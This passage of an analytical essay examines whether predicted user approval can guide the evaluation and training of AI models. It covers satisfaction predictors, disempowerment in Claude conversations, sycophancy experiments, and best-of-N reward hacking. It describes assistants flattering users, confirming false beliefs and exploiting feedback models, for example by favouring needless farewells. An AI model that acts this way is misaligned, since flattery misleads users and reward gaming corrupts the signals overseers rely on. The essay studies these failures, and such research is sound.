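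For the search engine data, Wang and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. For a valid answer, the reward was

R = 0.15 × (1 − |predicted score − user's score| ÷ 4) + 0.8 × (share of reference marks matched)

A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the reference marks. It tried to explain each training example five times, and the researchers kept only the attempts that reached the user's actual score. They took the majority mark for each signal, then dropped neutral marks and signals whose removal changed the predicted score by less than one point.

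Most of the reward depends on interpreting the signals as DeepSeek did. Suppose a user gave a 2. An answer that predicts 4 but matches two of DeepSeek's three reference marks earns 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.67, or about 0.61, while an answer that predicts 2 but matches none earns 0.15. The researchers designed the reward this way so that the model wouldn't learn from lucky guesses, in which a wrong explanation leads to the correct score, but no person checked whether DeepSeek's marks were right.

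### Separating inputs from training

On the search engine data, STaRS's scores correlated at 0.46 with users' ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional model with behavioural data and 0.37 for the best text-only method. The text-only methods prompted DeepSeek-V3.2 and did not learn from the ratings, whereas STaRS and the conventional models were trained on 5,271 rated searches. The conventional models also received DeepSeek's score for the overview's quality, which gave them a crude summary of the text.

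The untrained versions of STaRS allow a better comparison. They all used DeepSeek-V3.2, as the text-only methods did.

| Method | Behaviour | Trained on ratings | Correlation, search engine | Correlation, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only prompt | No | No | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| STaRS prompt without behaviour | No | No | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| All inputs, score given directly | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.38 |
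| STaRS prompt, all inputs | Yes | No | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Best conventional model | Yes | Yes | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Full STaRS | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | Not trained |

With the same prompt and no training, adding behaviour data raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41 on the search engine data and from 0.29 to 0.41 in the laboratory. These gains may be slightly inflated, because a prompt written for interpreting behaviour isn't the best one for judging text. Compared with the best text-only prompt, the gains were 0.04 and 0.08.

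On the search engine data, the gain also depended on the model interpreting each signal separately before scoring. A model that received all the inputs but gave a score directly did no better than the best text-only prompt. On the laboratory data, behaviour helped even without this step, but it did not make up for the loss of the overview's text, which lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.17.

Training had the largest effect on the search engine data. The full version of STaRS uses a much smaller model than DeepSeek, and training raised this model, Qwen3-8B, from a correlation of 0.27 to 0.46. Part of that gain made up for its weaker start, since DeepSeek had reached 0.41 without training. Other training methods gave lower correlations, 0.35 for ordinary fine-tuning on the users' scores and 0.41 for reinforcement learning without the reward for interpretations.

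The comparison lacks a text-only model trained on the same 5,271 ratings. If Qwen3-8B could reach 0.43 from the query and the overview alone, behaviour would account for only 0.03 of STaRS's lead over the best text-only method. Behaviour probably helps, judging by the untrained comparison, but the trained results can't show how much.

Even the full model only weakly predicts one person's opinion. Its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and they missed the user's score by 1.08 points on average.

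### When long reading is a bad sign

In ordinary web search, researchers usually treat more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the page was useful. After an AI overview, a visit that long could mean that the overview left out what the user needed, or that a good overview made them curious about a related subject.

Time spent on the overview itself is just as ambiguous. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 43 seconds to read 170 words, so 43 seconds on an overview of that length suggests one careful reading. If the overview has only 40 words, the user may have read it four times because it was confusing, or left the page open while doing something else.

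In one case from the search engine data, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and a colour scheme. STaRS attributed the long viewing time to a wordy overview, and the new search to the user having adopted the overview's suggested layout. A version trained without the reward for interpretations attributed the viewing time to a thorough answer and the new search to an unmet need. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" but not "Not What I Wanted".

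STaRS usually recovers the user's reasons less well than this. Across the 1,318 test searches, its interpretations included at least one of the user's stated reasons in 50% of cases, compared with 40% for the other version. Its score can be close even when its interpretations miss every reason the user gave, so a developer can use the score to find weak overviews but should not rely on the explanation when deciding how to fix them.

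Fixed rules did much worse. On the search engine data, a rule based on viewing time had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, and one based on clicks and new searches had a correlation of 0.18. Some companies still use such rules to judge their products. *SkillChain* (2026) describes a shopping assistant whose A/B tests count more time on the reply as better. The tests also count how often users scroll to the end, and the time spent helps show whether those users read carefully or scrolled fast. But an assistant could improve both measures by putting its answer in the last paragraph.

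A model can resolve some of this ambiguity if its input also includes what the user was reading. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) found that, in conventional web search, a satisfaction model based only on mouse movements, typing and reading time improved when given a language model's judgement of how useful each page was. Judgements of a page's usefulness helped more than judgements of its relevance to the query.

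### Polite customers who were not helped

Text is also ambiguous, and a sentiment classifier ignores much of the information in it. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) applied two GPT-5.4 prompts to 70,450 customer support conversations from an online fundraising platform, one to classify the customer's tone as positive, neutral or negative and the other to estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. In the 3,911 conversations that customers had rated, the satisfaction estimates correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.47) than tone did (0.36).

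Both prompts read the same transcripts, so the gain came from a better question rather than an added input. The comparison is also fairer than most, because neither prompt had learned from the ratings and both could use the customer's later messages. However, the scales differed, and a three-value label can't distinguish a 4 from a 5, which lowers its correlation with a five-point rating however well it captures tone.

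The scale can't fully explain the advantage in finding unhappy customers. Both methods found only about 30% (roughly 110) of the 355 conversations that customers had rated 3 or lower. To find that many, a support team would have to review about 220 conversations flagged for low predicted satisfaction, or about 370 flagged for negative tone.

Many of those customers were polite. One wrote a few civil messages about a refund, thanked the agent and then gave the lowest rating because the process was "too convoluted". The satisfaction prompt had predicted a 4. It had more information than the tone of the messages, but a cooperative customer looks much like a satisfied one in a transcript.

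Potteiger found that tone and predicted satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations. This figure makes sentiment analysis look worse than it is, because it includes conversations with a neutral tone and high predicted satisfaction, and people who get what they need often write in a neutral tone. Only about 8% of conversations combined a negative tone with high predicted satisfaction. The results come from one company's customers, and Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, whose platform ran the analysis.

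### Knowing how the user rates

All of these models use only information from the current session. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a record of the user's past ratings improves predictions. Participants in China used an assistant to plan recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill, and rated each reply from 1 to 5. The test covered 90 of the participants and 6,474 replies.

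To score a reply about a trip, for example, the evaluator starts with the user's ratings of replies about recipes, gifts and skills. A language model, Qwen3-8B, turns this history into a short memory that records the user's average rating, what separates a 3 from a 4 and a 4 from a 5 for this user, and the format they prefer. The model then scores the new reply using this memory. Finally, the system ranks that user's trip replies by score and adjusts the scores to match the distribution of the user's past ratings. If a user gave a 5 to 60% of past replies, the top 60% of the new ones get a 5.

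| Method | User's past ratings | Correlation with new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model trained on ratings | No | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Best general-purpose prompt | No | 0.21 |
| User's rating of the most similar past reply | Yes | 0.33 |
| Full evaluator | Yes | 0.36 |

In a test on 20 of the users, the same evaluator's correlation was 0.14 without the memory, 0.30 with it and 0.34 after the final adjustment. The user's history therefore more than doubled the correlation, a larger relative gain than behaviour produced in either STaRS dataset.

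Much of this gain probably comes from knowing how generous the user is. Copying the user's rating of a similar past reply, without judging the new reply, was almost as good as the full evaluator. Some people give nearly everything a 5 and others rarely go above 3. Because the correlations pool all users, a model that can tell the two groups apart gets a higher correlation. This is useful for estimating average ratings, but it doesn't help a developer choose a reply. If Dana is a generous rater, the model predicts higher scores for both the flattering reply and the critical one, so their order stays the same.

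The full evaluator did learn more than how generously each user rates. It was considerably better at detecting replies a user would rate 3 or lower, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.37, compared with 0.24 for copying a past rating. A personal preference for detailed plans or short answers could change how a user ranks two replies, and the memory is designed to capture such preferences. To show that it does, the researchers would need to compare predictions with ratings among the replies each user rated.

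Wang, Guo and colleagues also used the evaluator to compare seven assistants on 300 saved points in the conversations. The assistants' average predicted ratings for individual users ranged from 4.43 to 4.81. Nobody rated the new replies. The researchers recommend using the benchmark to screen assistants before a study with real users, not as a substitute for one.

### When extra inputs are worth their cost

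Clicks, reading time and the user's next message aren't available before a reply is sent, so the only extra signal to consider when choosing a reply is the user's history. History is worth using if it changes which reply ranks first, which a higher correlation across all users can't establish. A developer could test this by collecting several ratings from each of a few hundred volunteers and checking whether history improves the ranking of the replies each person rated.

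The history is also hard to collect. Participants in the benchmark study rated about 70 replies each. Cider Chat users rate about 0.6% of turns, so a user would need nearly 12,000 turns to leave as many ratings. The study also gave the evaluator profiles with details such as the user's age, occupation and spending habits, which many people would not want a chat company to keep for this purpose. The memory can also cause errors. When one user asked for help with an anniversary gift, the evaluator criticised the reply for ignoring the user's preferences about travel and language learning. For monitoring, a developer could first try storing only the distribution of each user's ratings, which might capture much of the benefit without keeping any conversations.

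Monitoring gives a developer more inputs. The user's next message should come first, because it is usually in the log already and often contains the user's judgment of the reply. Clicks and reading time are most valuable when there is no next message, as with search overviews and conversations that end after one reply. They add less when the transcript already records the same events, as it did for the TaskBot. They also intrude on privacy more than their names suggest, because interpreting them as STaRS does requires a record of which pages each person saw and opened.

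It is possible to put a rough price on a better predictor. Suppose a developer gets ratings from a random sample of users and runs a feedback model on everyone. The predictions can correct for a sample that happens to contain unusually good or bad replies, which reduces the variance of the estimated average rating to

1 − ρ²

of its original size, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. With the best text-only prompt for search overviews (0.37), 1,000 ratings become as informative as about 1,160. With STaRS (0.46), they become as informative as about 1,270. A company that could collect 10% more ratings would gain as much as it would from replacing the prompt with STaRS, without logging anyone's reading time. Part of the difference between the two also comes from training, which a text-only model could have as well.

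Extra inputs are riskiest in comparisons between versions of an assistant, because the new version may change what an input means. Ling and colleagues left the speech recogniser's confidence out of IQ-Net for this reason. An update to the recogniser can shift its confidence scores even if users notice no difference, which would move the quality measure too. Similarly, if a new version gives the same answers in half the words, people will spend less time reading them, and a model that learned to associate long reading times with satisfaction will predict lower satisfaction.

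## When people like replies that do not serve them

More data and better training can help a feedback model predict users' ratings more accurately, but can't correct the ratings themselves. The third premise, that a rating reflects what the user wants, can fail in three ways, and Dana's coffee van provides an example of each.

Suppose Dana asks whether she needs a permit to sell coffee on the street. The assistant wrongly says no, and she gives the reply a heart because she has no reason to doubt it. Unseen errors like this one also made P[Love] poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

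Dana likes the reply that calls her plan exciting because it gives her passing comfort. She already suspects that her sales estimate is too high, and the reply takes that worry away. She could judge the reply correctly if she stopped to think, and a month later she wishes the assistant had questioned the estimate.

Dana might also make a harmful request, such as asking for help with a loan application that hides her plan to quit her job. A convincing draft will please her, and may keep pleasing her because the bank carries much of the risk. A refusal would annoy her, as refusals annoyed some users in WildReward's data.

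A perfect predictor of likes would reproduce all three failures. Suppose 70% of users in Dana's position would like the flattering reply and 40% would like the critical one. A perfect feedback model would output 0.7 and 0.4, so it would always rank the flattering reply first. A mediocre model that misranked a quarter of such pairs would put the critical reply first in those cases. If the critical reply serves Dana better, a more accurate model produces a worse outcome. The same is true of the wrong answer about the permit and the misleading loan application. AUROC and calibration can't reveal the problem, because both measure only how well the model predicts likes.

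### Approval in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation is the kind that could lead to one of these outcomes.

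| Type of potential | What happens in a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type.

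Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, first removed conversations that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones, and kept about 7%. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, so the study provides little evidence about harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check these ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus's ratings matched the person's in 74% of the 350 cases and were within one level in 96%.

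These checks are too small to confirm the rates of severe cases. If Opus wrongly found severe reality distortion in just 1 in 150 of the conversations it rated, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases. The researchers also filled the validation sample with conversations that looked severe, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifier raises a false alarm in ordinary ones.

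To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on their sample of rated conversations, in which 79.8% of the thumbs were up. For all three types, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. This held across subject areas, so differences in subject do not explain it.

When the transcript suggested that harm had already happened, approval varied with the type of harm. It was still above the baseline among users who had adopted a false belief, for example that the police were secretly watching them. Most of these users never expressed regret, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed the error. Approval was well below the baseline among users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending an ex-partner a message that Claude had written. Some of them later wrote "it wasn't me", which fits the explanation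 that the reply had comforted them only briefly. Approval was also low for distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had found no real example to test that classifier on.

The contrast between false beliefs and regretted actions comes partly from the method. The classifier identified adopted beliefs from statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and regretted actions from statements such as "you made me do stupid things". People who write the first kind of statement are bound to give more thumbs-up than people who write the second.

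The higher approval of conversations with mere potential is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that users prefer to be misled. Rating is optional, and Anthropic points out that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The baseline also includes ordinary failures, such as code that doesn't run, which users give a thumbs-down even though their judgement isn't at risk. Many of the worst conversations lasted dozens of exchanges, and people who dislike an assistant don't usually stay that long. Still, the result shows that, on the whole, these replies did not put people off.

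The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, as did the thumbs-up share. A fall in ordinary mistakes could have raised both figures by itself, so the increases don't necessarily mean that users were rewarding worse advice.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on judgements of which reply is better. They created 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. It picked disempowering replies about as often as they occurred among the candidates. Anthropic had trained this model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so a model trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse.

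### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can compare two replies to the same problem, which isn't possible with Claude's logs. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where voters had said yes. On average, the models supported the writer in 51% of cases. In one case reported by The Decoder, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

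The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds. For some, the assistant took their side about as often as leading commercial models do. For the others, it did not take their side.

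Participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship (for example by apologising) and how good the advice was. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
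| Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI advice | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to put things right. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a neutral tone nor a label identifying the advice as AI-generated protected them from its influence. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic advice.

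The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Users may like such replies because they have little chance of noticing what was left out. Many participants described the sycophantic assistant as objective, fair or honest, so they seem to have overlooked the problem rather than knowingly accepted comfort.

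The evidence that the advice was harmful is strongest for the imagined conflicts, because Reddit's voters had agreed that the person was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving assistant may have made them too willing to do so. The experiments also had no neutral assistant, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The team measured intentions straight after the advice, so it is unknown whether anyone's relationships suffered.

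*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes a longer-term harm. People who talked to a neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. For those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and they became less satisfied with their social lives. The effect was small, but ratings of the chatbot's replies would either not show it or make it look like a success.

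### How much agreement people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that users don't always prefer more flattery. If they did, ratings would be a poor guide to any advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide an investment or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

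The ordinary chatbot was already biased, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The advice apparently contained enough new information to outweigh the bias. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the results, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

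For the more sycophantic version, the bias rose to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. In this experiment, a model that predicted ratings correctly would have favoured the less sycophantic chatbot.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that took the user's side with one that told the user they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant, which is already fairly agreeable, with an even more agreeable one. Naveed and Fain found that their accuracy-first assistant lost approval, but assistants told to be more sycophantic than the default gained none that they could detect. On one benchmark, the default model agreed with users' stated views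 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy-first version. Their studies each had about 50 people per version, so they could have missed a modest gain.

Users seem to like about as much agreement as current assistants provide, and to penalise an assistant that provides much less. If so, ratings would discourage extreme flattery, but they would also discourage developers from correcting the flattery that is already there. How much agreement users like probably also depends on the subject, since being told that you misjudged an investment is less painful than being told that you treated a friend badly.

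People can also recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. This makes it harder to treat every like for a flattering reply as a mistake, because some users may recognise the flattery and want it anyway.

### When overriding a rating is paternalistic

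A developer who decides that users are wrong to like a reply is overriding their judgement. This can be condescending, as some of the replies that *Who's in Charge?* classes as disempowering show. In one of its invented examples, a user with a report due hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, can't think straight, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat whatever is within reach, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds more doable.

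The classifier labelled the direct reply disempowering, but the preference model scored it higher, 0.84 to −0.14, and many people would also prefer it. The user made a clear request about a small matter, and the reply fulfilled it with no obvious harm. Penalising such replies would make the assistant more tiresome without protecting anyone.

The researchers warn that an AI may disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, even if its intentions are good. By their definition, deferring to someone else is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions the person would not endorse. They also accept that high approval may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. But a transcript usually can't show whether the user would endorse the result, so the classifier has to rely on outward signs such as commands and requests for decisions.

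Replacing users' ratings with other people's judgements also introduces new biases. The classifier in the Claude study learned its categories partly from examples that a model discussed with a researcher. The model that graded replies for the preference test sometimes gave different labels to replies that seemed the same, or treated the same advice as safe because it ended with a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well with such a grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

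Users' ratings are more trustworthy in practical tasks. About 40% of Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential, compared with roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A programmer who runs the code soon finds out whether it works and can rate it accordingly. However, the low figure doesn't prove that programmers benefit from the replies they like. The screening step removed purely technical conversations on the assumption that they were irrelevant, and a programmer can easily like code with an undiscovered security flaw.

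Even if every flagged conversation were harmful, the effect on average approval would be small. By Anthropic's figures, at most about 2% of conversations had moderate or severe potential. Suppose 90% of users approve of those conversations and 80% approve of the rest. Overall approval is then 80.2%, only 0.2 points higher than it would be without them. But if a new version doubled the share of harmful conversations to 4%, approval would rise to 80.4%, and a developer monitoring quality could mistake the change for a slight improvement.

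### Asking again later

A developer can separate mistaken approval from a reasonable preference by asking users to rate the reply again once they know more. *Who's in Charge?* detects regret only if a user returns to the same conversation and expresses it. A follow-up question would reach users who never come back to complain.

| What the first like reflected | Rating after time to reflect | Rating after learning the outcome |
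|---|---|---|
| Unseen error | Stays high | Falls |
| Passing comfort | Falls | Falls |
| Harmful request | May stay high | May stay high |
| Reasonable preference | Stays high | Stays high |

The idea comes partly from recommendation systems, where clicks have similar faults. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests showing people a summary of what they watched or read over the past month, giving them time to think about it, and asking how well it matches their goals. Many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect, and a system trained on viewing time would have no data on that disapproval.

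*RLHS* (2025) tested the approach with chatbots. Participants talked to an assistant, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the conversation, then rated it again after learning more about the outcome. For an assistant trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no detectable correlation with how much the decision had benefited the user. In hindsight, participants gave that assistant an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.71 for one trained on feedback that took later consequences into account. The result of a shopping decision is clear, and researchers can reveal it within minutes, which is rarely true of the results of advice about a career or a marriage.

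Later ratings have problems too. If Dana's van fails because of a wet summer, she might blame advice that was sound when she received it. She might also defend bad advice because she acted on it. A developer could reduce both effects by showing her the original exchange and what it got right or wrong, such as her estimate of 200 cups a day compared with her actual sales, and asking whether the reply was good given what the assistant knew at the time. The developer should request these ratings from a random sample of people who asked for advice on serious decisions.

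Dana's later ratings probably won't expose the misleading loan application, since she may be as pleased with it after a year as she was on the first day. To tell a harmful request from a reasonable preference, a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the law on loan fraud or the views of the people the request would harm. The charge of paternalism is weaker here, because the assistant would be protecting the bank rather than Dana.

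## Choosing and training replies by predicted approval

Monitoring an assistant does not change its replies. When a developer uses predicted likes to choose which reply a user sees, or to train the assistant, the argument needs its fourth premise, that replies chosen for a high predicted rating also get a high real one. Selecting for high predictions weakens the link between predicted and real ratings, even if the feedback model is unbiased on ordinary replies and ratings perfectly reflect what users want.

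### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose an assistant writes three replies to the same message. Users would like reply A 60% of the time, B 50% and C 40%. The feedback model scores one reply 15 points too high, one 15 points too low and one correctly, and each way of assigning the errors is equally likely.

| Errors for A, B and C | Scores | Winner | Winner's true chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
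| +15, 0, −15 | 75, 50, 25 | A | 60% |
| +15, −15, 0 | 75, 35, 40 | A | 60% |
| 0, +15, −15 | 60, 65, 25 | B | 50% |
| −15, +15, 0 | 45, 65, 40 | B | 50% |
| 0, −15, +15 | 60, 35, 55 | A | 60% |
| −15, 0, +15 | 45, 50, 55 | C | 40% |

In five of the six cases, the selected reply is the one with the most inflated score. The selected replies have an average score of 66%, but their true average is 53%. A random choice would give 50%, so selection adds three points rather than the apparent 16.

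*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which is about AI systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best-scoring one, gives a general rule. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner's lead over the average candidate is

apparent gain = σ × κ

true gain = *h*² × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. κ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 2.51 for 100. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also describes selection as acting on quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If noise accounts for half the variance, only half the apparent gain comes from better quality.

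Under this rule, extra candidates always help, although they also widen the gap between score and quality. But in the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quality did not always rise with the score, and noise alone cannot explain this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a second mechanism, extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Strong selection favours unusual cases, where the score may no longer track quality at all.

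Suppose σ is 10 percentage points and half the variance is noise, but 2% of the candidates are needless farewells. Suppose also that the feedback model scores these farewells above all other candidates, although users like them 10 percentage points less often than an average reply.

| Candidates | Chance that a farewell wins | True gain from noisy scores alone | True gain with farewells |
|---|---|---|---|
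| 4 | 8% | 5.1 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 15% | 7.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 33% | 9.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 87% | 12.5 points | −7.0 points |

AUROC would barely reflect this. If 2% of the disliked replies outscore every liked one, and the model ranks the rest perfectly, its AUROC is still 0.98.

Training can do the same damage with only four candidates, because each round changes what the assistant writes in the next. If the assistant imitated the winning replies exactly, the share of farewells would rise from 2% to 8% after one round, 28% after two and 73% after three. Developers usually slow this by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model.

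### Selecting less greedily

One remedy is to stop increasing N before quality falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as N grows, the true quality of best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once. If it rises and then falls, the best N is at the peak. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), the outcome depends on whether most of the very highest-scoring answers are right or wrong.

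A developer can also keep N fixed and choose less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks reply *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

e^(λ*s*ᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(λ*s*ⱼ)

where the sum covers all the candidates. When λ is 0 the choice is random, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 4 and scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, the three replies have a 67%, 24% and 9% chance of being the one the user sees. One inflated score then no longer settles the matter, but an accurate high score also counts for less.

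Khalaf and colleagues found that this kind of hedging reduced reward hacking in language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots and found a modest benefit. With 75 candidates, no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, as one would expect if the models share some of their errors.

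Khalaf and colleagues find the best N or λ using a sample of replies with both predicted and true scores. For a chat assistant, the true scores would have to come from users, so the developer needs real ratings of the selected replies to know how far to trust the predicted scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* describes a warning test that requires only predicted scores, but it is designed for questions with right and wrong answers whose scores form two distinct groups, and predicted likes seldom separate that cleanly.

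### Ranking by predicted dissatisfaction

Researchers tried ranking replies this way on weaker chatbots before anyone trained a large assistant on predicted hearts. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) worked with Chirpy Cardinal, a bot that talked to Alexa customers in the Alexa Prize competition. An annotator labelled 3,240 user messages for signs of dissatisfaction, such as "that's not what i said" or a request to stop. A classifier trained on these labels estimated the user's dissatisfaction in about 394,000 exchanges. See and Manning then trained another model to predict that estimate before the user responded.

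The predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the estimates. A version given only the earlier conversation reached 0.25, so much of the model's predictive ability came from detecting whether the user was already annoyed. In a sample of 100 exchanges, the model's predictions had no detectable correlation with whether the bot had just made a mistake. The model had little chance to learn to detect mistakes, since users complained immediately after only 8 of the 53 messages that contained errors.

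The model was still somewhat useful for ranking replies. For 270 conversations in which the user was clear and not yet dissatisfied, the researchers generated 20 replies and selected the one with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction. An expert compared it with a random choice from the other 19, without knowing which was which, and preferred the selected reply in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%. A model that mostly detects the user's mood can still rank replies because all 20 follow the same conversation, so any difference in their scores comes from the replies themselves.

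The test used one evaluator and no users, and it compared the chosen replies with random ones, which are easy to beat. The model had also learned that questions such as "Did you have fun?" drew fewer complaints than "What happened?". With many more candidates to choose from, the bot might therefore have asked cheerful questions whatever the user had said.

### Selecting for replies, length or joy

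The choice of signal also affects which replies are selected. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and the users' answers to them. They trained separate classifiers to predict whether the user would answer, whether the answer would have at least 5 words, whether it would have at least 20, and whether it would have at least 5 words and a tone labeled "positive or neutral", "positive" or "joy". Existing models labeled the tone of the users' messages.

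Each classifier then chose one of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared each classifier's choices with BlenderBot's usual replies in 100 conversations, and in another 100 for the 20-word and tone signals, which had done best in the first 100. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the classifier's choice won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 also checked 200 replies per signal for unwanted behaviour.

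| Predicted user response | Average classifier score, usual → chosen replies | Lead over usual reply | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual reply) | – | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any answer | 0.957 → 0.999 | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | 0.332 → 0.708 | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | 0.587 → 0.740 | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | 0.524 → 0.634 | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
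| Positive, at least 5 words | 0.506 → 0.742 | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | 0.486 → 0.766 | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads for 20-word answers and for joy were significant at the 5% level. Selecting for any answer raised the classifier's score almost to its maximum without making the replies better. It also produced the most controversial replies, which Pang and colleagues think may provoke people into answering once more. People may write a long answer because they are interested or because they are angry.

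Selecting for joy cut controversial replies from 34 to 17 out of 200. Selecting for an answer raised them from 34 to 49, but the evidence for this effect is weaker because the increase is small enough to be due to chance. Fewer controversial replies aren't always an improvement, since a bot that avoids them may also avoid serious subjects.

Every signal raised the share of replies that sought information, from 32.5% to between 41% and 60%, and some of the added questions were off topic. Crowdworkers judged the selected replies, but no users received them, so the experiment did not test whether users would have answered more often, at greater length or with more joy.

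### Meta trains an assistant for hearts

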